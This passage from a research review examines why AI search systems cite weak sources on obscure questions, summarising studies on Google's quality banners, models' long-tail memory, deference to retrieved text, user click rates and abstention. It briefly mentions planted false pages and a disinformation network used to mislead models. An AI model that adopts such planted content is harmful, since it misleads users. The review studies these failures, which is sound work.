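The banner could also appear or disappear within hours for the same query. In June 2024 the researchers repeated the original 301 queries about every four hours for just over two weeks. The banner always appeared for 40 queries, sometimes for 90 and never for 166, and the other five returned no results. It appeared in 56 of 73 searches for "mrna prions", which brought up anti-vaccine articles. Changes in the search results explain part of the variation, since queries with steadier results had steadier banners, but the researchers found no simple rule that explained every case.

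The banner also never appeared when a query restricted the search to a named site, even one with the lowest possible quality score. Someone could therefore share a link to a search that returned only pages from a site known for health misinformation, and Google would show no quality warning.

Google seems to have dropped the low-quality banner in August 2024, and better results don't explain the change. For queries that had the banner in both of the first two rounds, the average site quality score was 0.627 in March, with the banner, and 0.619 in September, without it. When the banner was in use, the researchers' classifier found 29 to 58 times as many low-quality data voids as Google marked. That ratio depends on a model trained on a few hundred examples, but a simpler test had a similar result, with Google putting the banner on fewer than 1% of the results pages with an average quality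 score of 0.5 or below.

In the first round, a filter that used only this cutoff would also have let through most of the pages that Google marked with a low-quality banner. Fewer than a fifth of those pages had an average score that low.

Even a consistent banner might not help a model that uses search. Google wrote the banners for people, and the search results that Claude receives, for example, include no reliability rating. Guerra and colleagues note that an ordinary results page lets a person see an odd mix of blogs and fringe forums, which a written answer can hide. The banner for poor matches, which Google was still showing in September 2024, might be the most useful one to pass on to a model. A model that knew the search had found few good matches would have reason to lower its confidence, regardless of the sources' reliability ratings.

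### What stricter filters cost

A search system could solve the coverage problem by removing every site that has no rating. Suppose ratings cover the same share of reliable sites as weak ones, 80% for the well-covered question and 20% for the obscure one. On the obscure question, this filter would leave fewer than one weak page on average, and the weak share of the candidates would fall from 70% to about 10%. But it would also remove 24 of the 30 reliable pages. On the well-covered question, it would remove 18 of the 90 reliable pages, which the user would hardly notice.

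The loss is worse when a question has only a few reliable pages. If there are three, and each independently has an 80% chance of being unrated, the filter removes all three about half the time. The model then has to abstain or answer from memory. For a drug dose, "I don't know" is often better than an answer from an unknown site, but for the abbot, the user loses a good answer to avoid a mistake that would have done little harm.

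For a very rare disease, official sites may offer only two paragraphs, while a small patient group advised by the few doctors who treat the disease may offer fifty pages. A strict rule for medical sources would probably remove the group's site along with those selling miracle cures.

Pushing unrated sites down the results is less severe than removing them. On a well-known dispute, it puts them below dozens of rated pages, where a model may never read them. But if the question is obscure, most of the pages may be unrated, so their order stays much the same. Demotion then does little harm to small reliable sites, but it also does little to keep weak ones out.

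Liu and colleagues suggest other defences but have not tested them. A search system could limit how many citations go to any one site, give less weight to new posts on open platforms, or look for clusters of similar posts published at the same time. They warn that a limit on each site could worsen answers to narrow questions that depend on a specialised source. If one archive holds all the records of an abbey, a good answer should cite that archive repeatedly.

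Giving less weight to new pages has a similar drawback, because a retired historian's first website, like a spammer's, has no links, few visitors and no rating. None of these studies measured how many reliable small sites a stricter filter would remove, so nobody yet knows whether it would do more good than harm for obscure questions. To tell the historian from the spammer, a search system or a model would have to check the pages themselves, for example whether the references exist and support the pages' claims. Counting references would not be enough, because the planted pages had them too.

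## Why does the model not catch a weak source itself?

A language model can catch some weak sources by comparing a page's claims with what it learned in training. If a page gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, almost any model has learned enough to detect the error. This check works poorly on obscure subjects, because the model's own answers there are often wrong or missing. The model could still judge the page by who wrote it and what it is based on, but experiments suggest that current models do this unevenly, and they often answer without opening the page.

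### What models remember about rare subjects

Language models answer questions about a fact more accurately when it appears more often in their training data. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about the poet's birthplace. BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. The researchers also trained a smaller model with and without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Removing the documents sharply reduced accuracy on questions that originally had many, which suggests that the documents caused the higher accuracy. People who could read the background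 text did best on the rare questions, so those questions were not harder in themselves.

For *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues (2022) wrote 14,000 questions about subjects of varying popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, GPT-3 was right 19% of the time, and a much smaller open model did almost as well, at 15%. The researchers concluded that building bigger models would do little to improve answers about rare facts.

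That forecast now looks too pessimistic. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model an article's text up to the point where a fact appeared, and counted the fact as stored if the model could supply it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. The researchers then asked four questions about each fact without the article. Two of the four were reversed, such as asking who played their first gig at the Boardwalk club instead of where Oasis played theirs. When they answered without reasoning first, the same models missed at least one of the four for 25% to 33% of the facts. Popular and rare facts differed by only a few percentage points in storage, but often by more than 25 points in recall.

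When the models reasoned before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly. A reasoning model should therefore be better at noticing when a page is wrong. But every fact in the test came from Wikipedia. A minor abbot who appears in a single manuscript may not be in the training data at all, and reasoning cannot recover facts that the model never stored.

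The effect of popularity also varies between models. *Beyond Questions* (2026) reports that Llama 4 Scout recalled less than 10% of the facts tested, whether or not the subject was popular. *CommonWhy* (2026) tested everyday reasoning using the same kinds of inference for famous and little-known subjects, and every model did worse on the little-known ones.

A poor memory would do less harm if the model's confidence fell with its accuracy. Research reviewed by Badhe and colleagues found that models make more errors about less popular subjects, but their confidence does not fall to match. Part of the reason is that training rewards models for continuing text in a likely way. A model with no record of a particular person from 18th-century France may call him a peasant, because most people there were.

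*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined questions that small open models got wrong with at least 95% confidence, and ranked every word or word fragment with which a model could have begun its answer. For rare facts, the beginning of the true answer typically ranked 42nd for Mistral-7B and 16th for Qwen-8B. For Mistral-7B, more than a third of the true answers were outside the top 100, compared with fewer than 8.3% for common facts. A model that is this confident and this far from the true answer has little basis for recognizing that a page needs a second check.

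### Why a poor memory makes a poor check

Suppose that 70 of 100 pages give the right answer and 30 give a wrong one, and that the model never makes the same mistake as the page. On a famous subject, the model's own answer might be right 90% of the time. Its answer will then differ from all 30 wrong pages and from seven of the right ones. Of those 37 pages, 81% are wrong, so a mismatch is a strong sign that the page is wrong.

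On an obscure subject, the model's own answer might be right 20% of the time, close to what Mallen and colleagues found for GPT-3. If 30 of 100 pages are wrong, the model's answer will differ from all 30, but also from 56 of the 70 correct pages. Only 35% of those 86 pages are wrong, barely more than the 30% of all pages, so a mismatch with the model's answer is a poor reason to reject a page.

Agreement between a source and the model's memory can also mislead. If the only text about the abbot is one forum post, the model may have learned his dates from that post or a copy of it. When a search returns the post, its dates will match the model's memory, but the match won't be evidence that they are right.

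The less confident older models were in their own answers, the more often they adopted a document's. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) found this by asking six models 1,294 questions, first without a document and then with one in which the researchers had changed the answer. Even when GPT-4o had been right and the document was wrong, it switched to the document's answer 61% of the time, and Claude Opus did so 31% of the time. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) also found that GPT-4o and a smaller model could abandon correct answers when given wrong text.

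Models used general knowledge to reject the most extreme errors. Asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation in adults, GPT-4o answered 20 mg, while the reference answer was 30 mg. It adopted a false figure of 45 mg when a document gave one, but rejected 300 mg. Similarly, a model that was never trained on anything about the abbot can reject a page that dates his death to 1899, because he was medieval. But if the page gives 1321 and the manuscript gives 1312, general knowledge won't reveal the error.

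The link between fame and resistance to false text is weaker in some newer models. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models a false statement, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for the capital. In 17 of the models, answers came from memory more often when the country's name was more common in text. In Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested, the name's frequency made no difference. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that models trained on far more text may have stored even the rarer facts firmly. World capitals are well documented, though, so the study covers only mildly obscure facts.

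The wording of the question often mattered more. Changing it could shift the share of answers a single model gave from memory by as much as 95 percentage points. All 31 models were also more likely to adopt a false claim when a fluent passage elaborated on it than when it was simply stated. Web pages are usually closer to the fluent passage, so tests with one-line falsehoods may overstate how often a model answers from memory instead of adopting a false claim.

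### Swapping names in the search results

Chen and colleagues, who compared AI systems' sources with Google's, also ran an experiment on how much the retrieved text affects an answer. They used GPT-4o and requests for rankings. The popular requests were for things like the best family SUVs, and the niche ones for things like the top family law firms in Toronto. The experiment had four steps:

1. A version of GPT-4o with web search collected snippets relevant to the request.
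2. GPT-4o ranked the cars or firms with those snippets in front of it.
3. The researchers changed the snippets. They either shuffled their order or picked two names at random and swapped every mention of one with the other.
4. GPT-4o produced a new ranking, and the researchers calculated how many places the names had moved on average.

They repeated the shuffling test with an instruction to use only the snippets and no prior knowledge.

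| Change | Popular subjects | Niche subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Two names swapped | 2.60 places | 4.63 places |
| Snippets shuffled | 2.30 places | 4.15 places |
| Snippets shuffled, with the instruction to use only snippets | 1.52 places | 0.46 places |

Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o uses search results mainly to confirm its existing judgments about popular subjects, and to form new ones about niche subjects. Consistent with this, about 16% of the names in rankings of popular subjects appeared in none of the search snippets, so they must have come from the model's memory. For the car maker Infiniti, the figure was 73%. The researchers also had GPT-4o compare the names two at a time, and built a second ranking from its choices. The two rankings agreed at 0.91 for popular subjects and 0.56 for niche ones, on a scale where 1 means an identical order.

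The swap is weaker evidence than it looks that GPT-4o was following the text. Shuffling the snippets moved the rankings nearly as much, even though it added no information. A model that followed the swapped text perfectly would only make the two names trade places. In a list of ten, the average shift per name would then typically be about 0.7 places, and at most 1.8. A shift of 4.63 must include a lot of other movement, perhaps from names entering and leaving the list, which the researchers' formula has no rule for counting. The safer conclusion is that GPT-4o's rankings of niche subjects were unstable and could shift with small changes to the search results.

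When GPT-4o had to ignore its memory, shuffling hardly affected the niche rankings (last row of the table), so some of the instability may have come from combining the snippets with a vague memory. But a stable ranking can still be wrong. A model that uses only the snippets can't check them against its own knowledge, and it may put a law firm first because the firm's marketing page does.

The experiment tested one older model on a type of request that often has no single right answer. The popular and niche requests also differed in geographic scope, since car reviews are national and law firms are local. The researchers did not vary page quality, so their results don't show whether GPT-4o would have given an independent review more weight than a firm's own website.

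### Which source wins when pages disagree

A model that knows nothing about a subject can still prefer an institutional source to an individual one. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested this with invented people, buildings and companies, so that the models could not rely on memory. They showed 13 open models two tables that differed on one detail, such as a person's nationality, and attributed each table to an invented source. Overall, the models favoured government agencies, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual.

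This preference is a sensible default, and it should help on obscure questions when an official page exists. But the models were given only each source's name, and they gave extra weight to made-up newspapers such as the Melvidra News Press. Partisan websites that pose as local newspapers, like those in the election audit described earlier, could benefit from the same preference.

Repetition could reverse the models' preference for a government source. When the researchers showed a social media user's table twice and a government agency's once, all 13 models favoured the social media user. The average shift was about 30 percentage points, and about 34 when the two copies came from two different users. When the researchers put both users' names above a single copy, the shift was only about six points and the models still favoured the government agency. The models responded far more to repeated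 text than to the number of people behind it. A historian would give more weight to two independent witnesses than to one witness quoted twice.

This could matter a great deal for obscure subjects, where pages often copy each other. A wrong date on one genealogy site may appear on a dozen others, while the correct date is on a single archive page. In the test of long research tasks described earlier, however, additional misleading documents had little effect after the first. The results are hard to compare because the models in Schuster and colleagues' experiment saw only a few short tables and had to choose an answer without reasoning. They were also fairly small models from before 2026. Telling them to consider credibility and ignore repetition reduced the effect but mostly did not restore their original preferences. Retraining one model worked better.

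Most of the models also chose an answer when they had no good basis for one. The researchers added the option "Can't be answered" to questions where two equally plausible tables disagreed. OLMo-2 32B gave that option a probability of 0.2%, whether or not the tables had named sources. Qwen2.5 32B was one of the few that used it often, at 59% without named sources and 46% with them.

Earlier work looked at the text of the pages instead of the names attached to them. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models two real web paragraphs from opposite sides of a contentious question, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and recorded which side the answer took. Adding scientific references to a paragraph or rewriting it in a neutral tone had no effect or made it less persuasive. Adding a line saying that the paragraph was about the question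 made it more persuasive, although the line contained no evidence.

Those models, which included GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, are now old. They also saw no web addresses or dates, so they could not have recognised a reputable publisher. Wan and colleagues left out the sources' names, and Schuster and colleagues left out differences in writing, so neither team tested how a model weighs a reputable name against a close match to the question. A model may have to do that on obscure subjects, as with the university catalogue and the forum post in the earlier example about the abbot.

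### Answering without opening the page

A model cannot check a page's references if it has read only a snippet of the page. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, tested how often this happens, using 225 facts that changed after the models' training ended, such as a footballer's club or a company's quarterly revenue. GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, opened no page in 53.6% of its attempts with OpenAI's own search tool. In one attempt, it ran one search, received 18 results and opened none. It then cited an old article on PayPal's website and wrongly confirmed that Alex Chriss was the company's chief executive, although Enrique Lores had taken over five months earlier.

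The researchers then gave Luna and six set-ups of open models the same ten search results for each fact, with the option of opening the pages. Across all seven, answers based only on snippets were worse:

| | No page opened | Page opened and cited |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated answers | 6.4% | 1.3% |
| Answers citing a page that contradicts them | 6.4% | 2.3% |

These totals combine very different models, which may explain part of the gap. Qwen3-8B, the least accurate on direct questions, opened no page in 76% of its attempts, compared with 2.6% for gpt-oss-120b. The search setup also seems to affect how much a model reads, since Luna opened no page in 9.9% of its attempts here but in 53.6% when it used OpenAI's tool.

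A smaller experiment gives better evidence that reading helps. Walters and colleagues asked three open models to check 50 false claims, each saying that an athlete still played for a former club. When Gemma-4-31b had to find the right page among the search results, it accepted 14 of the 50 claims, without opening a page in any of those 14 cases. When the researchers put the same page in the prompt, it accepted none. The number of claims accepted by Gpt-oss-20b fell from 11 of 47 to 1 of 50, but the number accepted by Qwen3-8B fell only from 16 of 49 to 8 of 49.

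The model can therefore answer from old memories even when the right page is in front of it. To see how this happens, the researchers tracked which club Qwen3-8B favoured at successive stages of its internal processing. In the failed cases, it favoured the new club for a while, then switched to the old one in the final stages.

The study did not compare obscure facts with well-known ones. Outdated memories may be less of a problem for obscure subjects, because the model has fewer memories of them. Reading only snippets may be more of a problem, because a snippet can contain the abbot's date of death without the footnote where the author says it is a guess. Snippets also leave out more on some subjects than on others. They contained the current answer for 90% of the financial facts, 72% of the sports facts and only 8% of the changes to drug labels.

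### When following the page is right

A model may be right to defer to a page on an obscure subject. If its own answer has a 19% chance of being correct and the page has a 50% chance, following the page gives more than twice as many right answers. In ClashEval, when the document was right and a model's own answer was wrong, the six models corrected their answers to match the document 79% to 90% of the time.

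Mallen and colleagues also found that search helped most with questions about the least popular subjects. When they gave GPT-3 a Wikipedia passage with each question, its answer changed from wrong to right on 17% of questions and from right to wrong on 10%. The passage contained the right answer for 88% of the questions in the first group, but only 14% in the second. The best results came from a system that searched only when a question was about a less popular subject and relied on the model's memory for the rest.

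Following the page makes sense when the page is more likely to be right than the model, which depends on where the page came from. Mallen and colleagues searched only Wikipedia, where editors can correct mistakes. A system that searches the open web mainly for obscure questions will use it most where reliable pages are scarcest. The search may also miss the right page. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) notes that some search tools that match pages by meaning do far worse than older keyword methods on simple questions about particular people and things, and work well mainly for names that were common in their training data.

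Even when following the page is the best choice, it does not justify a confident answer. The model can give the page's answer and still give the user a fair idea of the risk that it is wrong, for example by writing "One forum post gives 1321, and I found nothing to confirm it."

The argument also covers only the choice between a page and the model's memory. If a search returns both the parish register and the forum post, a model that follows retrieved text could follow either one. It doesn't need to know anything about the abbot to see that one is a register and the other is a post with no citations.

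## Can users tell when an answer rests on a weak source?

Users mostly cannot tell, because in ordinary browsing they almost never open the pages that an AI answer cites. Those who do open them often keep a wrong answer anyway. No study has compared how well users check obscure answers with how well they check well-known ones, so the evidence about obscure answers is indirect. The most useful evidence comes from experiments in which people used Google to check false news stories. Searching did harm when it returned poor pages, even when the subject was heavily covered.

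### How often people open the sources

The best record of ordinary behaviour comes from the Pew Research Center. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) followed the browsing of 900 US adults through March 2025, including 91,121 visits to Google search pages. About 18% of the searches produced an AI Overview. People clicked a source cited in the Overview on about 1% of visits to those pages. They also clicked ordinary results less often than on pages without an Overview (8% of visits against 15%) and stopped browsing more often (26% against 16%).

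Some of these people had no reason to click, such as those who only wanted the time in Tokyo. The 1% figure also leaves out some clicks, because the researchers counted only the first three sources in each Overview and only the next page each person visited. They collected the Overviews in April, so some may have differed from what people saw in March. Even if the true rate were five times higher, people would still not open a cited source in 95% of visits.

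People open more sources when asked to judge an answer. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 students assess the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. ChatGPT's references drew the most attention, with a click rate of about 12% and a mouse-hover rate of about 22%. The students mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5, including with systems whose references were poor. Twelve students are too few to give reliable rates, but they clicked strikingly little given that their whole task was to judge accuracy.

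*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found a higher rate. In an online experiment with 308 people, participants opened at least one source in 25.8% of the cases where sources were available, though 189 people never opened one and 45 did every time. In a smaller study by the same team, 16 people explained their reasoning aloud on a video call and checked sources in 64% of the cases where ChatGPT gave them. The team warns that thinking aloud can change how people behave. Someone asking a chatbot a question at home, unobserved, probably behaves more like the people in Pew's data.

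### What opening a source achieves

The 308 participants each answered eight questions with help from "Theta", an invented AI system that was wrong half the time. The questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, came from children's books of surprising facts. Theta's reply sometimes included an explanation, three links, or both. The table gives the share of participants whose final answer agreed with Theta's.

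| What Theta's reply contained | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Agreed when Theta was right |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 78.2% | 67.2% |
| Answer and links | 68.2% | 73.4% |
| Answer and explanation | 82.8% | 78.2% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 76.9% | 79.9% |

Links alone helped people reject wrong answers and accept right ones. Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer whether it was right or wrong. Search-using models normally give both links and an explanation, and when people saw both, they accepted wrong answers almost as often as when they saw no evidence.

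When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't open them. This difference may overstate how much checking helps, because people who open sources may be more careful in general. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding links also raised people's average confidence from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale, although 68% of people still chose the wrong answer.

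These conditions made checking easier. The links were real, relevant and mostly accurate, and for the Brazil question they included the CIA's World Factbook. The questions were hard because few people knew the answers, but reliable pages covered them well. If the only page about a minor abbot is a forum post with the wrong date, a user who opens it will find the same date the model gave. Kim and colleagues suspect that bad links could make a wrong answer look more trustworthy, but they did not test this.

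### Irrelevant links also win votes

In the Search Arena data, users saw two anonymous answers to their own question and could vote for the better one. Miroyan and colleagues used about 12,000 of these votes to estimate how an answer's features relate to winning. Answers with more citations tended to win, with a coefficient of 0.209. On the usual reading, a typical lead in citations (one standard deviation) corresponds to about 23% higher odds of winning.

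The researchers then had a language model check whether the cited pages supported the claims in about 800 conversations. Irrelevant citations (coefficient 0.273) were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones (0.285). This would be expected if few voters opened the links, because the two kinds look the same until someone clicks. But these are correlations, and answers with many links may be better in other ways.

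The type of source mattered too, though less. Users slightly preferred answers that cited technology sites, community blogs and social media, and slightly disliked those that cited Wikipedia. Miroyan and colleagues looked at some of the losing answers and suggest that Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or too slow to cover recent news. Votes like these reflect how well a page seems to fit the question much more than whether someone has checked it.

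### When checking makes things worse

Users who skip the links and search independently may become more likely to believe false information. In five experiments reported in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023), Americans judged whether recent news articles were true, with or without searching online first. Six professional fact-checkers judged the same articles. In the first four experiments, searching raised the share of people who believed a false or misleading article by 5.7 to 7.1 percentage points. In the fifth, where the researchers could confirm that people had searched, the rise was 10.7 points.

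Searching could also overturn a correct first impression. In the second experiment, 17.6% of the people who had correctly called an article false called it true after searching. Only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed an article called it false after searching.

The fifth experiment recorded what Google showed each person. The harm appeared among people whose results ranked in the lower half for site quality. People in the upper half believed false articles about as often as those who had not searched, so searching did not harm them, but it did not help them spot the falsehood either. The researchers caution that this comparison does not prove that the quality of the results caused the difference, since people chose their own search terms. People with weaker digital skills more often pasted in the article's headline or web address, and 77% of such searches returned at least one unreliable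 news site, compared with 21% of other searches.

One false article warned that Covid-19 lockdowns and vaccine mandates would bring an "engineered famine". Of the searches that used that phrase, 63% returned an unreliable site, compared with none of the searches that used "famine" without "engineered". Although Covid-19 was one of the most heavily reported subjects in the world, searching for this phrase led people into a data void, where there are few reliable results to find.

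Aslett and colleagues tested popular articles on Covid-19 in their fourth experiment. They expected that thorough reporting might weaken the effect, but found a rise of 6.7 points, about the same as for other news. The effect was also similar, at 6.6 points, when new participants judged the second experiment's articles three to six months after publication. Heavy coverage of a subject evidently does not guarantee coverage of each claim about it. How easily a user can check an answer may therefore depend more on whether reliable pages address the exact claim than on how famous the subject is.

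Searching also made people more likely to believe true articles, by 15 points in the fifth experiment, mainly those from little-trusted sites. Finding other pages that repeated a story seems to have made people believe it, whether or not it was true.

The participants were checking news articles, not AI answers, and they used Google as it was several years ago. But a user who checks an AI answer could easily run into the same problem. If the answer repeats an unusual phrase from a weak page and the user searches for that phrase, the search will probably lead back to the same page or to copies of it, and the user will then count one source twice.

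### Do the answers carry a warning?

A warning inside the answer would reach even the users who never click. Three of the studies described earlier counted such warnings, but each counted something different:

| Answers examined | What counted as a warning | Share with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| About 150 that used or cited a planted false page | A flag on the planted content | 26.8% |
| 34 that cited the Pravda network | Naming Pravda as a source of disinformation | 3% |
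| The same 34 | Any caution that the claim was unverified or tied to disinformation | 59% |
| About 600 that contained a risky shopping site | Advice to avoid the site | 9% |

The two middle rows describe the same answers, so the definition alone can move the rate from 3% to 59%. The stricter definition is often more useful to users, because "this claim is unverified" helps them judge only one claim, while "this site publishes propaganda" also helps them judge the next answer that cites the site.

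The wording of a question may also make a model respond more cautiously, as it may have in the Guardian's test, but most obscure questions sound harmless. In the planted-page study, Guerra and colleagues found that models flagged the false content slightly more often when the user sounded sceptical. If that pattern holds, users who don't express doubt are slightly less likely to get a warning, though they need it most.

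Chatbots also differ in how often they warn shoppers about risky sites. According to Antipov, ChatGPT included a warning in 24% of its answers that contained such a site, compared with an average of 9% for the three chatbots.

None of these figures includes false alarms. A model that added "please verify this" to every answer would score 100% on some of these measures, and its users would learn to ignore the warning. To know whether a model's warnings help users tell weak sources from reliable ones, researchers would also have to count how often it warns about reliable pages.

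### Answering when the evidence is missing

Early AI search tools were very bad at declining to answer when they should have. In a February 2025 test described in the Tow Center's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, researchers at Columbia University gave eight tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the 1,600 queries. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 of its replies and never declined. Microsoft's Copilot was the exception, declining more questions than it answered.

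Anyone could have caught these errors with a Google search, because the researchers had picked excerpts that brought up the original article in the first three results. The tools are long out of date, but the test shows that a model can state a wrong answer confidently even when checking it takes seconds.

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, studied whether search makes models less likely to abstain from answering. They gave nine models 1,188 questions, half of which had no proper answer. The unanswerable questions asked about the unknown future (who won the 2030 World Cup), assumed something false (how many eggs tigers lay) or left out something essential (the capital of Georgia, which could be the country or the US state). On these, a model was marked correct if it declined to answer, asked for clarification or expressed real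 doubt.

With search, the models' accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the rate at which they correctly declined to answer the others fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. Much of that drop comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight fell only from about 52.7% to 50.2%, and one of them, Kimi-K2, did slightly better with search. Search thus did little harm to most models. The bigger problem is that they failed to abstain about half the time with or without it.

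When the researchers let OpenAI's o4-mini run more searches per question, its accuracy on answerable questions stopped improving after about seven searches, while it became steadily less likely to abstain when it should have. These models are no longer current, and most of the searches covered only Wikipedia, so results might differ on the open web.

Finding a page with negative evidence did help, such as one that corrects the false assumption or confirms that nobody knows the answer. This could put obscure questions at a disadvantage. Many pages explain that a famous mystery remains unsolved, which gives a model good reason to abstain, but hardly any page says that the records do not give a minor abbot's date of death. Xie and colleagues did not compare famous and obscure questions, so this disadvantage is only a plausible consequence of their result.

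The same thing happens with shopping advice. ConsumerAffairs' *AI can recommend fake companies just as confidently as real ones* (2026) reports an experiment by the marketing agency Fractl in which AI models recommended an invented company in up to 100% of test runs. Shoppers would find no bad reviews to warn them about such a company.

### When few people check

Suppose that a check finds 80% of the errors in answers about a famous subject but only 20% of those about an obscure one. That is a large difference in difficulty. Its effect on users depends on how many of them check:

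| Share of users who check | Errors that go unnoticed, famous subject | Errors that go unnoticed, obscure subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.2% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 92% | 98% |
| 26% | 79% | 95% |
| 100% | 20% | 80% |

If a tenth of users check the answer, the share of errors that go unnoticed rises only from 92% for the famous subject to 98% for the obscure one. At the 1% click rate in Pew's data, the difference almost disappears, because the typical user doesn't check the answer in either case.

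The 80% figure is also generous. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, opening sources corrected only about 17% of the errors of the people who opened them, even though the sources were good. This assumes that those people would otherwise have done no better than the rest. The real gap between famous and obscure subjects may therefore be smaller than the one in the table, because people are poor at checking both.

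The difficulty of checking probably matters more for public correction, meaning the chance that anyone notices an error and gets it fixed. This is an inference from made-up numbers, since no study has measured it. Suppose again that a tenth of users check. If 1,000 people receive the same wrong answer about a famous dispute, about 80 will notice, and one of those may be a journalist or may complain to the company. If three people receive a wrong answer about the abbot, the chance that at least one notices is about 6%. That chance would be about 22% if the abbot's date were as easy to check as the famous claim. The extra difficulty therefore lowers each person's chance of noticing by six percentage points, and the chance that any of the three notices by 16.

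The number of people asking affects whether an error is noticed even more than the difficulty of checking does. If 1,000 people asked about the abbot, about 20 would notice the error, even though it is hard to check. Errors in answers to rarely asked questions would go uncorrected even if they were easy to check.

The calculation assumes that everyone receives the same error, although answers often change from one run to the next. It also assumes that the people who notice the error tell someone who can act on it, and that the three people who ask about the abbot are ordinary users, although some may be specialists.

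## How can a test separate scarce sources from poor choices?

A test can separate scarce sources from poor choices by grading every page the search returned, as well as the pages the model cited. A weak citation is a poor choice if the search also returned a better page, and a sign of scarcity otherwise. No existing benchmark compares obscure and well-known questions in this way, though several have parts that such a test could use. Nobody yet has a trustworthy set of grades for obscure pages.

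### Choosing the questions

Earlier comparisons changed several things at once. The Guardian, for instance, worded its two sets of questions differently. Chen and colleagues did too, and they also decided for themselves which brands were niche. A better test would separately vary how popular a topic is, how disputed it is and how hard it is to verify, while keeping the wording the same.

A test can use a question template to vary how popular, disputed and easy to check a question is while keeping the wording the same. "When was X born?" is popular, undisputed and easy to check if X is Claude Shannon. It is popular but disputed if X is Genghis Khan, because historians give several different years. The question is obscure if X is a serving county councillor, but the answer may be quick to find on the council's website. It is obscure and hard to check if X is a minor medieval abbot, and also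 disputed if two local historians disagree about him.

Questions can be obscure or well known, disputed or undisputed, and hard or easy to check, which gives eight combinations. With 85 templates, each used once per combination, the test would have 680 questions, half of them obscure, half disputed and half hard to check. Questions for some combinations would take a lot of searching to find, such as those about a famous fact that nobody disputes but hardly anyone could confirm.

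A balanced set like this can test only the first part of the claim, that obscure questions get weaker sources. The second part, that obscure questions are also harder to check, can't be tested this way because the set is deliberately built without that link. Testing it would take a random sample of the questions people really ask, with the popularity and difficulty of each one measured.

The obvious measures of the three properties can all mislead.

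Researchers often measure a subject's popularity by the views of its Wikipedia article, but questions about a famous subject can still be obscure. Millions of people read about Paris, for example, but hardly anyone asks when a particular side street got its drains. A news story can also multiply an article's views for a week, and the most obscure subjects have no article.

Using the number of published fact-checks to measure how disputed a claim is would favor well-known claims, because fact-checkers choose claims that spread. A disagreement between two local historians would score zero. The 2,281 controversial questions that Zhang and colleagues used have a similar bias, since they came from popular Quora questions that language models had marked as controversial. Asking a specialist whether competent sources disagree would be slower but more accurate.

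The time an expert needs to confirm an answer is a reasonable measure of a question's difficulty, but a medievalist with library access may confirm in ten minutes what an ordinary user never could. An expert may also stop at the first plausible page, so a fast check could be wrong. Checking takes longer when good pages are scarce, which makes difficulty and scarcity hard to separate. The councillor's birthday helps separate them, because a phone call could settle it even if the council had no website.

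### Source regret

Source regret is the reliability of the best candidate page minus the reliability of the page the model cited. Reliability here runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a model answers one famous question and one obscure one:

| | Best candidate page | Cited page | Source regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous question | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Obscure question | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

The obscure answer has the weaker source, but the model made the better choice there, citing a page only 0.05 less reliable than the best one available, compared with 0.10 for the other answer. The cited page's reliability fell by 0.45 between the two answers because the best available page was worse by 0.50 and the model's better choice made up 0.05 of that. Someone who graded only the cited pages might blame the model for the fall.

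Regret can make a model look worse on famous questions, because its choice can score further below the best page when that page is very good. Measured as a share of the best page's score, regret is 11% for the famous question and 12.5% for the obscure one, so the obscure choice now looks worse. It helps to compare the model with a random pick. If the candidates average 0.60 on the famous question and 0.20 on the obscure one, a random pick has an average regret of 0.30 on the famous question and 0.20 on the obscure one. The model avoided two thirds of that regret on the famous question and three quarters on the obscure one, so its obscure choice looks better again.

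If scarcity explains the whole pattern, the best candidate page should be worse for obscure questions, but the model should still beat a random pick by about as much as it does on common ones. If poor choices explain it, the model's advantage over a random pick should shrink. The same records would also give the ratio *r* from the earlier odds calculation, which measures how strongly a model favours reliable pages.

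The search system can also miss good sources. An archive might have a page about the abbot with a reliability of 0.80 that the search never returned. The search would then account for 0.40 of the lost reliability, and the model's choice for only 0.05. Librarians would have to search the whole web for the best page, for at least a sample of the questions, to detect this.

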